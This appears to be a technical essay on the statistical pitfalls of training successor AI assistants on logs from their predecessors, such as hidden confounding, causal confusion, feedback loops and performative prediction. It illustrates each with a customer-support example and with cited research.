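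Handovers help in both groups but appear to hurt overall, because most of the cases handed over were hard. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that appears in each of several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, find it in recommender logs, where the deployed system is the confounder because it determines which items users see.

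Importance weighting with the true propensities corrects the distortion even without the flag, provided the assistant saved them as it acted. Of the 166 settled handovers, 90 had a propensity of 0.9 and 76 had a propensity of 0.1, so the estimate for handing everyone over is (90/0.9 + 76/0.1) / 1,000 = 86 percent. For handing no one over, it is (4/0.1 + 648/0.9) / 1,000 = 76 percent. If engineers instead estimate the propensities from the log, they will get 0.26 for every handover and end up with 64 and 88 percent again.

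The corrected estimates are noisy. With 1,000 conversations, the 10-point advantage of handovers has a standard error of about 9 points, because each handover from an unflagged account counts ten times. The engineers can reduce this to about 3 points by comparing outcomes only among conversations that had the same probability of a handover. In this example, that recovers the flag, because only flagged customers had a 90 percent chance of a handover. In real logs, these probabilities vary for many reasons at once and seldom identify a hidden input so clearly. The engineers also can't use them to estimate how well a successor that reads the flag would do, because without the flag nobody can work out what it would have done in each logged conversation.

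### What the shop would have to save

Human decision-makers, such as physicians choosing a treatment, can't state the exact probability that they would have chosen differently. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) notes that insurance claims also lack the medical histories and notes on severity that may drive a physician's choice. An AI system receives its inputs as data, and its software computes the probability of each action in order to pick one, so the shop could store the inputs and probabilities exactly. Few logs are that complete, however, and *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that even automated systems at technology companies depend on features that nobody logs.

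A log often contains only the visible messages, but the assistant may also have acted on its memory of earlier conversations or on a *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model. If the shop told its assistant to avoid handovers during a busy week, that week's log will have few handovers and many complaints about slow deliveries, which will make handovers look better than they are.

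Routing causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop runs two models and sends difficult questions to the larger one. The larger model will have the worse ratings, even if it would do better on every question. To correct for this, the engineers need the probability that the router would choose that model as well as the probability of each reply, which doesn't account for how the question reached the model. If the router follows a fixed rule, some combinations of question and model never occur.

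Filtering can spoil a log that was complete when the shop recorded it. Suppose the 90 flagged conversations in which a handover failed led to disputes, so the legal department removes them. The propensities in the remaining 910 records are still accurate, but the estimate for handing everyone over rises from 86 to about 95 percent.

Users also choose what to ask, and the assistant's propensities don't account for that choice. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled replies they receive. A reward model fitted to their ratings may predict that everyone likes jargon. They tested the problem on a public set of human preferences, in which some prompts ask for help and others try to elicit harmful replies. Half of their simulated raters judged replies by helpfulness and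 half by harmlessness. When each group rated only the type of prompt that matched its criterion, the trained reward models predicted just under 55 percent of preferences correctly on the other type, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy improved as more raters in the training data judged the other type of prompt. A model design that discouraged inferring the rater's goal from the prompt also helped, but it needed training data that stated each rater's goal, which ordinary logs don't.

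### When a model's own actions count as evidence

A hidden influence can also cause errors once the trained successor is in use. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A sequence model, the type behind today's language models, learns from logs of the expert's pulls and payouts. The logs don't record which arm was best.

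As a predictor of the expert, the model works well. If the expert pulls arm 3, then arm 3 is probably the best, and the model rightly expects more pulls of it. But now the model plays by itself, by drawing each pull from its own predictions. It happens to pull arm 3 first and wins nothing. Two pieces of evidence enter its next prediction:

- An expert would be 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm.
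- The missing payout is only 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 as likely if arm 3 is the best arm.

The model multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by 6 because it chose that arm, and by 1/3 because the pull failed. Together these factors double the odds, so the probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a failure. Another failed pull would double the odds again. The factor of 6 is a mistake, because the model chose arm 3 at random and its choice contained no information about the machine. Without that factor, the probability falls to 1/13. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. In two of their three 20-round sample runs, the model settled on a wrong arm.

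Their cure is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, meaning events that someone brought about from outside and that therefore carry no information about their usual causes. If θ is the hidden fact (which arm is best), a the action and o the observed result, the two calculations are

- as evidence: P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

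With the second formula, the model tried several arms and mostly pulled the best one by the end of all three runs.

The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose human agents can see the courier's tracking data, but the engineers train an assistant on the agents' messages without that data. When an agent writes that a parcel is at the depot, it almost always is. The assistant learns to write such sentences, and after writing one, it continues as though someone had checked.

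Correcting this in training is harder than writing down the formula. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model takes its own action, an expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training makes the expert's action more probable. A fixed log can't replace the expert, because it doesn't contain what would have followed if the model's action differs from the logged one. The engineers could switch to another logged conversation in which someone took that action, but the hidden facts may differ there. Ortega and colleagues stress that a larger log would not help, and they leave learning from logs alone as an open problem.

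They also explain that conditioning on actions is harmless if no hidden factor influenced the original actor. It does little harm if the observations reveal the hidden factor almost completely, as a detailed opening message from a customer might. An AI predecessor can meet the first condition exactly. If February's assistant receives everything January's assistant received, January's actions contain no further information about the case. The shop can lose this advantage, for example by deleting database lookup results from the training transcripts to protect customers' privacy.

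Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested the five-armed problem over 2,000 steps with many combinations of noise. A model that learned only from the expert's log sometimes repeated its first arm indefinitely, and when it did, it was right in one run out of five. Small changes in the noise determined whether this happened. That fits the arithmetic above, where the outcome depends on whether the pull or the payout provides stronger evidence. Models trained on-policy matched the expert wherever the payouts carried any information. In two simulated running tasks, letting an imitator see the last five steps made it worse on average if it learned from the log alone, but caused no such sharp decline if an expert corrected the imitator's own runs.

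Even on-policy training has limits if the original actor's extra information never becomes visible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns when the training data contain only video. It provides an algorithm for determining whether imitation is possible in such cases, given a diagram of what influences what.

Some developers of language models now create this difference in knowledge on purpose. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a model acts as its own teacher. The student attempts a problem, then the same model is shown the reference answer and indicates how it would have continued at each step. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that took over from failed attempts reached the right answer 77 percent of the time, compared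 with 37 percent for the student. The student can't fully copy this teacher because it doesn't see the answer. At best, it can match the average of what the teacher would do across all the answers that are possible given what the student sees.

That average can be useless. *PAST* (2026) gives a model the task of writing a string of ones and zeros that are all the same. The student writes random digits and succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time with ten digits. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds. But before the attempt is finished, that last digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. Averaged over both cases, the teacher gives one and zero equal probability at every position, as the student already does, so the student learns nothing.

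Extra information can still help in practice. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the same information can help models trained to follow instructions but harm models trained to reason at length. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) proposes training the teacher and student together in one set of parameters and rewarding the teacher for staying close to what the student would do.

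### Copying the wrong cause

A log can also mislead because it contains too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from a camera behind the steering wheel. The picture includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's behavior almost perfectly. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. *Causal confusion* is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies an action as its cause. A shop's log could lead to the same mistake if a status field changes to "handed over" a moment before the system saves the record.

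To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks: two simulated control problems and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One version also saw the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Both versions predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. But when the networks performed the tasks themselves, the version that saw previous actions either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or failed completely. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

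They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who had trained models to drive in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, by 5.72 and 2.55 around these averages, but the distances are far apart. The first column should worry anyone who trains on logs. Choosing by that column would favor the worse driver, and engineers would be making the same kind of choice if they compared two successors by how well each predicts the predecessor's held-out conversations.

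De Haan and colleagues' remedy requires some live trials. They train a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then try hiding different subsets and keep the choices that earn high rewards. This took tens of trial runs on the two control problems, whereas a rival method needed about 1,500 on one of them. The remedy also worked in the games, but only after another network had compressed each screen into 30 to 50 separate features. Hiding individual features works less well if each one mixes causes of the predecessor's actions with things that merely accompanied them.

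Later work addresses particular forms of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the previous action, using a method that needs no live trials during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked to direct the imitator to the relevant parts of the image. Reward models can also have the problem, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which it persisted even with large numbers of human preferences.

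*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) is the closest test for language-model agents. It examines whether an agent's actions depend on the user's request or only on the agent's surroundings. All five models sometimes acted without first obtaining an intelligible goal. During training with complete task descriptions, attention to the description gradually declined. Causal confusion would predict this decline if the surroundings are usually enough to guess the right action. A penalty that kept predictions responsive to changes in the task raised success on unfamiliar tasks. Unlike the dashboard light example, the experiment doesn't isolate a single misleading input, so it is weaker evidence about the cause.

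### Setting a limit on hidden confounding

Suppose the shop saved neither the flag nor the propensities. No calculation could then recover 86 and 76 percent from the bottom row of the first table, but the engineers could still work out how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

Kallus and Zhou express this strength as a number Γ (gamma). From the log, the engineers estimate the odds of a handover at 260 to 740, or about 0.35. The true odds may be different for customers whose cases would turn out well and customers whose cases would turn out badly. Γ is the largest factor by which the true odds may differ from the estimate, in either direction, and Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. If the estimated weight of a record is w (one divided by its estimated propensity), its true weight lies between

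1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + (w − 1) × Γ.

Giving every success the largest allowed weight and every failure the smallest produces the highest settlement rate consistent with the log. Doing the opposite produces the lowest. For the shop, the results in percent are:

| Limit on confounding | Hand everyone over | Hand no one over |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 64 | 88 |
| Γ = 2 | 39 to 83 | 84 to 91 |
| Γ = 6 | 13 to 96 | 72 to 96 |
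| True value | 86 | 76 |

At Γ = 2 the ranges don't overlap, so engineers who settled on that limit would still draw the wrong conclusion. The real confounding is much stronger than that limit allows. The assistant handed over 94 of the 140 customers whose cases a handover would fail to settle, which gives odds of about 2, or 5.8 times the overall estimate. A limit of 6 allows for this, and both ranges then include the true value, but they overlap so much that engineers can't use them to rank the two policies.

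Kallus and Zhou's method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, and keeps the baseline if no policy reliably beats it. If Γ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows.

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had linked the therapy to 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease, but researchers stopped treatment early in the parallel randomized trial because heart disease had become more frequent. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome combined measured blood pressure with an artificial bonus for treatment, and they varied the size of the bonus. With a moderate bonus, rules that ignored hidden confounding did worse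 than treating nobody, while the cautious rules did better for some values of Γ. With a large bonus, the cautious rules treated too few women and did worse than the rules that ignored confounding.

The result therefore depends on Γ, which can't be determined from the log. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, measuring how much the odds of treatment change, and judging whether a missing variable could matter as much. Engineers with an AI predecessor may have a better option. If they have kept January's assistant and suspect that it relied on a risk flag, they can run it on the same messages with and without the flag and measure the change directly, although they can only test influences they think of.

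Limits of this kind become much less useful in long conversations. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss alone determines whether the outcome is good, so the true success rate is 50 percent whatever the system does. With Γ = 2, the system takes a certain action with probability 0.59 after heads and 0.41 after tails. If it makes one decision, then in the log, the action appears to lead to a good outcome 59 percent of the time and its alternative 41 percent. If it makes ten decisions, always taking the action appears to succeed 97 percent of the time and never taking it 3 percent.

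Useful bounds are still possible if hidden information influenced only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated hospital patients with sepsis, where unrecorded illnesses affect the first decision about antibiotics and staff then follow standard protocols. They generated data with Γ = 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics first was better for any assumed limit on Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound showed this only up to 1.75. A support conversation might fit this pattern if, for example, unrecorded information affects only which team handles it.

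### Outcomes that the decision prevents

Sometimes a decision determines whether there is any outcome to record. A judge who sets bail must predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, but only released defendants can do either. In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem*. It is especially difficult when judges respond to things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Among defendants with identical files, the judge releases the more reassuring ones, so the outcomes of those released make the detained ones look safer than they were.

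If a court assigns cases at random, differences in how leniently judges release defendants can help test an algorithm. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 700. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and marks the riskiest 200 for detention. That leaves 700 releases, as many as the strict judge made, and the court knows what all 700 did. If 70 of them missed court, compared with 100 of those the strict judge released, then adding the algorithm to the lenient judge's decisions results in fewer missed appearances than the strict judge's decisions at the same rate of detention. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method *contraction*. It can only test rules that detain more people than the most lenient judge does, and it gives no information about the 100 defendants the lenient judge detained.

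In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. The estimate depends partly on how they filled in the outcomes of jailed defendants, and they used differences in leniency between judges to check it.

### Refused requests

When an assistant refuses a request, the log has no record of what an answer would have led to. Suppose customers ask the shop's assistant 1,000 questions about mixing cleaning products. It answers 950 of them, and the shop learns of one injury. It refuses the other 50 because they look dangerous. The injury rate of 1 in 950 doesn't apply to those 50. The log also can't show whether the refusals were necessary, because it would contain no outcomes for those requests whether they came from poisoners or from parents worried about fumes.

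Two versions of an assistant with different refusal thresholds can take the place of the two judges if the company assigns users to them at random. The engineers can then test a stricter rule on the log of the more permissive version. They find the answered questions that the rule would have refused, then count the injuries it would have prevented and the useful answers it would have withheld. As with bail, they can't test a rule that is more permissive than both versions.

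The comparison with bail fails in several ways. Courts know who missed a hearing, but a company seldom learns what someone did with an answer, so the log may lack the outcome that matters even when the assistant answered. Detention also stops a defendant from acting, whereas a refused user can rephrase the question, split it into harmless-looking parts or ask a different system. Users with bad intentions may look for the permissive version, and its users are then no longer comparable with those of stricter versions. Every version should refuse the most dangerous requests, and answering a random sample of them to learn the consequences would be indefensible.

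Unlike courts, developers can have a candidate model write an answer to a refused request without sending it to anyone, then ask experts how dangerous the answer is. A chemist can say whether the instructions would produce a toxic gas, but not whether the person who asked would have followed them.

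## What theory says about many rounds of retraining

A shop that replaces its assistant every month gets a new log from each version, so it can try new behavior one month and learn from the results the next. For simplified models, theorists have worked out how many deployments it takes to find a good policy, and where the process settles if nobody explores and each successor does whatever looked best in the logs so far. Each of these models differs from a language model in ways that affect the answer.

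### How many deployments it takes

In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) count deployments instead of conversations, because a company with many users can fill a large log quickly but may need a long time to test and approve a new policy. An algorithm has *deployment complexity* K if, after K deployments, it has at least a 1 − δ probability of returning a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. Each deployment may collect N conversations. The engineers fix N in advance, and it may grow only polynomially with the problem's size and the required precision.

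Huang and colleagues work this out for *linear* decision problems. A conversation has H steps, and d known features describe each combination of situation and action. The expected reward and the probability of each next situation are both weighted sums of those features.

Suppose first that every deployed policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same situation. The hardest linear problems then need on the order of dH deployments, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. Such a problem has about dH independent unknowns, and each deployment of a deterministic policy reveals only a few of them, no matter how many customers it serves. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 200 deployments if we ignore constants, or about 17 years of monthly releases.

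A policy that acts partly at random, or treats different customers differently, can try many things at once. The lower bound then falls to the order of H / log_d(NH), which is H up to a logarithmic factor. It doesn't fall to a constant, because the policy rarely reaches late situations until it handles the early ones well. For example, if only one of ten possible replies keeps the customer talking at each step, an assistant that knows the right replies up to some point and then guesses gets one step further with one customer in ten and six steps further with one in a million. A log of a million conversations therefore covers about six new steps, and the next assistant can start guessing from there. Huang and colleagues expect the same in medical treatment, where patients may refuse to continue if an early stage fails, leaving too little data on the later stages.

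Larger logs barely speed this up. With 10 features, 20 steps and 50,000 conversations per deployment, the formula gives 20/6, or about 3.3 deployments. With 500 million conversations per deployment, it gives 2.

The limit on N matters because one deployment would be enough if N could grow exponentially with H. An assistant that replied at random would eventually follow every path, and the engineers could use importance weighting to evaluate any policy from the log of its replies. In the ten-reply conversation, this would take about 10²⁰ customers.

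Known algorithms come close to these bounds. Qiao and Wang (2022) present one in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that finishes in H deployments and needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² conversations in total. It assumes that some policy can reach every direction of the feature space at every step. For 10 features, 20 steps and a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 20, the total is about 320 million conversations. Qiao and Wang also prove that no method can use this few deployments and also minimize the losses during learning, which fall on the customers served in that period.

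These figures don't carry over to a language model. Nobody knows a short list of features in which customers' reactions are linear. The bounds also describe the worst case for a learner with no knowledge of what lies ahead, while a language model starts with knowledge from elsewhere and may predict well many steps beyond any log. Finally, the bounds assume that the environment stays the same, but real customers adapt. The log will still lack late turns that no earlier assistant reached. Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments can be enough if episodes start from a wide range of situations. A shop could arrange this by letting the assistant take over conversations that human staff have begun.

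More rounds alone aren't always enough. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a related linear setting in which learning from a single fixed batch can take an impractical amount of data. It proves that the number of batches needed to avoid this grows with the number of features, d, although only as fast as log log d, so going from one batch to two doesn't always help.

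### Successors that never explore

Suppose the shop has two strategies for complaints about damaged goods. Strategy A settles 60 percent of cases and strategy B settles 50 percent, but nobody knows this. January's assistant tries each one five times. The probability that A shows at most one success is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.087.

The engineers then see a success rate of 20 percent or less for A. Unless B did just as badly, they train February's assistant to use only B. February's log contains no uses of A and 1,000 uses of B, about 500 of them successful. A's record hasn't changed, so March's assistant uses B too, and so does every later one.

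Some mistakes correct themselves. Suppose A and B are each tried five times, and A succeeds three times while B, by luck, succeeds four. February's assistant uses B, which settles only about half of the cases, so March's assistant returns to A. The error becomes permanent when A's recorded success rate is lower than B's true rate, because the shop keeps collecting evidence about B and no more about A. With five trials each, the chance is about 19 percent that A succeeds at most twice and B succeeds more often than A.

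A learner that always takes the option with the best record so far is called *greedy*. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that more early trials reduce the risk of lock-in only slowly. If the shop starts with N₀ trials of each option, and the options differ by less than about 1/√N₀, the probability that a greedy learner never uses the better option again is at least on the order of 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the trials may therefore only halve the risk. The bound drops quickly once there are enough trials to tell the options apart.

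They also prove that pessimism of any strength has the same problem. The penalty is largest for the option with the fewest trials, which gives the learner even less reason to go back to A. Pessimism protects the next assistant's customers, but over many generations it can lock the shop into an inferior strategy. Optimism works better. If, in even a small share of its choices, the learner values each option at the high end of what the data allow, the risk of lasting lock-in falls exponentially with the degree of optimism. Making that share smaller mainly raises the one-time loss from learning.

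*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies when greedy learning can fail permanently, assuming there are finitely many possibilities for how the options perform. This can happen if there is a *decoy*, a possibility the learner can't rule out in advance, in which B is the best option and performs exactly as it really does. In the shop, the decoy is a world where B settles 50 percent of cases and A only 20. More data on B can never rule this out. If the engineers knew that the two rates add up to 110 percent, there would be no decoy, because a rate of 50 percent for B would imply 60 for A.

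Variety among customers can also substitute for exploration, because different actions look best in different situations. Slivkins and colleagues find that this can work if rewards are a linear function of the situation's features and the customers are diverse enough. It almost always fails if the only assumption is that similar situations have similar rewards, which is closer to what engineers know about open conversation.

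A language model also differs from a greedy learner because it samples its replies, so strategy A keeps some probability unless training removes it. If the engineers train each successor to imitate only the settled cases, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per generation, and A would recover from 1 percent of replies to half in about 25 generations. This recovery requires A to appear in the logs. If A has a probability of 1 percent and the log has 100 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that A never appears, which leaves the next model no example of it to imitate.

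### Records that depend on where someone looked

The engineers in the last example knew how often the assistant had tried each strategy, but some logs record only what people found, not how thoroughly they searched. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software used to decide where police patrol.

The model has one officer and two areas. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, colored by area. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same color.

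If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, then with probability 1 the second area ends up with all of the patrols. An area with more patrols produces more records, and those records bring it more patrols.

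Retraining on successful cases follows the same arithmetic, but the result is welcome in the shop's case because the shop wants to use the better strategy every time. In policing, the same result is a failure because Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would be 48 and 52 percent. The loop can therefore select a good action and still give a badly wrong estimate of how the options compare.

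Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is. These reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Based on those estimates, the area with the most recorded incidents should get 57 percent of patrols when paired with the area with the second most. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives that area about 60 percent.

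Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the records. If the officer goes to the first area 90 percent of the time, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in the other area. A crime in the first area then enters the data at a rate proportional to 0.9 × 0.1, and a crime in the second at a rate proportional to 0.1 × 0.9, so the effect of the patrols cancels out. They point out that importance weighting would make the same correction without discarding any records.

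When Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn with discovered crimes only, the uncorrected version eventually sent every patrol to the busiest area, while the corrected version approached the right split. They also ran 300 simulated years of PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its allocations swung widely from run to run without settling at the right rates, but fluctuated around them after the correction. In all of these tests, they assume that recorded crime tracks real crime wherever the police look, though they acknowledge considerable evidence that it doesn't.

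A shop could create the same loop if its quality reviewers mostly read conversations on topics where they have found faults before, and its engineers treat the number of faults found as a fault rate. Because the shop chooses which conversations to review, it can record each one's chance of being selected and correct for it, as long as every topic keeps some chance of review. The urn model fits a language model's own behavior less closely, because it assumes two areas with fixed crime rates and no connection between the evidence from each. A language model receives many kinds of request, its users react to it, and training on one topic changes its answers on others.

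### Models that change what they predict

The crime rates in the urn stay the same whatever the police do. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) consider models that change the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining then follows the rule

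θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose half of the shop's cases are simple and half are complicated. A model predicts each case's chance of settling, and staff put more effort into cases with higher predictions. For every 10 points that a prediction lies above or below 50 percent, the true rate moves 2 points in the same direction. The engineers start with a model that predicts 50 percent for everything:

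| Model | Predicted (simple / complicated) | Actual (simple / complicated) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% |
| Second | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% |
| Third | 74% / 26% | 74.8% / 25.2% |
| Stable point | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is *strongly convex* and smooth and ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. Under these conditions, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If any one of these conditions fails, they can construct a case in which retraining never settles.

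Retraining can fail to settle when a small change in a prediction causes a sudden change in behavior. Suppose a shop sends customers to a pickup point whenever its model predicts less than a 50 percent chance of a queue. If the model predicts no queue, everyone goes there and a queue forms. The retrained model predicts a queue, nobody goes, and the next model predicts no queue again. No stable point exists, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

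Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good model, even by the measure used to train it. In the shop, the most accurate model would predict 83 and 17 percent. The true rates would then be 77 and 23 percent, but its average squared error would still be lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188). Its extreme predictions push the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. This model is also worse for customers with complicated cases, who settle 30 percent of the time under the first model, 25 percent at the stable point and 23 percent under the most accurate model.

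Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that retraining can converge to the worst possible model. In one case of their example, the model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, the data always equal z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Starting from θ = 1, the data are 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. On those data, θ = 0.75 gives the lowest loss, −0.28. But when the engineers deploy that model, the data move to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. Each later round also lowers the loss on the old data but raises it after deployment, as θ approaches 0, where the loss after deployment is highest. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, but in this example the limit is too loose to exclude any model.

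In both examples, the model's influence is weak enough for retraining to converge. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers influence of any strength. It assumes that the average outcome for an item is α times its quality plus β times the score that the current model gives it. If β is 1 or more, plain retraining makes the scores grow without limit. But a system that only ranks items can rescale its scores after every round, and Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches the ranking by quality. Suppose clicks depend 90 percent on the model's scores and 10 percent on quality, and the scores start out uncorrelated with quality. The angle between scores and quality, treated as vectors, then falls to within 10 degrees in at most 24 rounds.

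This result differs from the story of strategies A and B, where retraining never found the better one, because Hardt assumes every kind of item stays in the data in large enough numbers to measure its average exactly. Strategy A dropped out of the log after a few unlucky trials. The ranking result also requires the model's influence to be about equally strong for all items. With plain retraining, an item of quality 50 and an influence of 0.5 settles at a score of 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100, while a worse item of quality 40 and an influence of 0.7 settles at 40/(1 − 0.7) = 133.

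Several of these assumptions fail for language models, so the convergence guarantees don't apply. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters, and training doesn't find the exact minimum. Users remember earlier assistants, so the data depend on earlier deployments as well as the current model. Developers also change the architecture, the other training data and their aims between generations. The warning from Miller and colleagues' example doesn't need these assumptions, because one counterexample is enough to show that a model can do well on its own traffic without being good.

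### Mixing model outputs with human data

Language models also learn from web text that people produced with earlier models. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study how far training on earlier models' outputs can shift a measurable property of a model's own outputs, such as the share of photographs of female health workers that it labels "nurse". The first model learns only from human-labeled examples. Each round then adds m new examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the current model, and the developer trains the next model on all the data collected so far.

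Their central condition is *consistent calibration*. A training method meets it with error δ if, on average, the property differs by at most δ between the model's outputs and its training data, whatever labels those data have. They prove that the property then never drifts from its value in the human data by more than

δ × (m + k)/m.

To derive the formula for the long run, let b be the drift in the model's outputs. A fraction k/(m + k) of this drift passes into the newest data, and training adds at most δ, so b can be no larger than δ + b × k/(m + k). Solving for b gives the bound. If the model labels 80 percent of new examples, the drift can reach 5δ, and if it labels half of them, 2δ. The proof also assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data set gets larger.

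How a model chooses its outputs has a large effect on δ. Suppose that two thirds of the women in a set of 1,000 photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label will label all of them nurses. If the next round adds 200 human labels and 800 of the model's to the original 1,000, the share of nurses in the data rises from 67 to 80 percent. A model that samples its labels will choose "nurse" two thirds of the time and leave the share unchanged. But it will mislabel 44 percent of the photographs instead of 33, so developers who look only at accuracy will prefer the model that always gives the most likely label, even though it is less stable.

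Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. The first was image classification with a data set in which half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points with 80 percent model labels and by 0.3 points with 50 percent. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the data set had grown tenfold. Although the classifier always gave its likeliest label, networks that fit their training data exactly can still reproduce the proportions in those data. This has been observed but not proved in general.

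In the second task, visual role labeling, a model identifies what is happening in a picture and who is doing it. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities for which about 70 percent of the pictures showed women. The first model labeled 90 percent as women, so δ was about 20 points and the bound allowed any result. After 16 rounds, the share labeled as women was 97 percent when models supplied 80 percent of the labels, and 95 percent when they supplied half. For activities that mostly showed men, the labels shifted toward men.

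In the third, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completed sentences from a collection that included toxic ones. The model wrote 80 percent of the new examples. In one version it sampled from its likeliest words, and in the other it used *beam search*, which looks for the most probable completion as a whole. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The results over 13 rounds were:

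| | Toxic completions | Quotation marks per completion |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 14.5%, no change | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Beam search | 14.5% to 11.5% | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Toxicity fell under beam search because the first model was less toxic than its data, where the rate was 23 percent, and the loop increased that difference, so drift can look like an improvement. The rise in quotation marks under beam search exceeded the predicted bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make it too small, and beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated. When they trained the model five times as long, so that it nearly memorized its data, beam search ended at 0.8 quotation marks. But the model also became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came from the training data.

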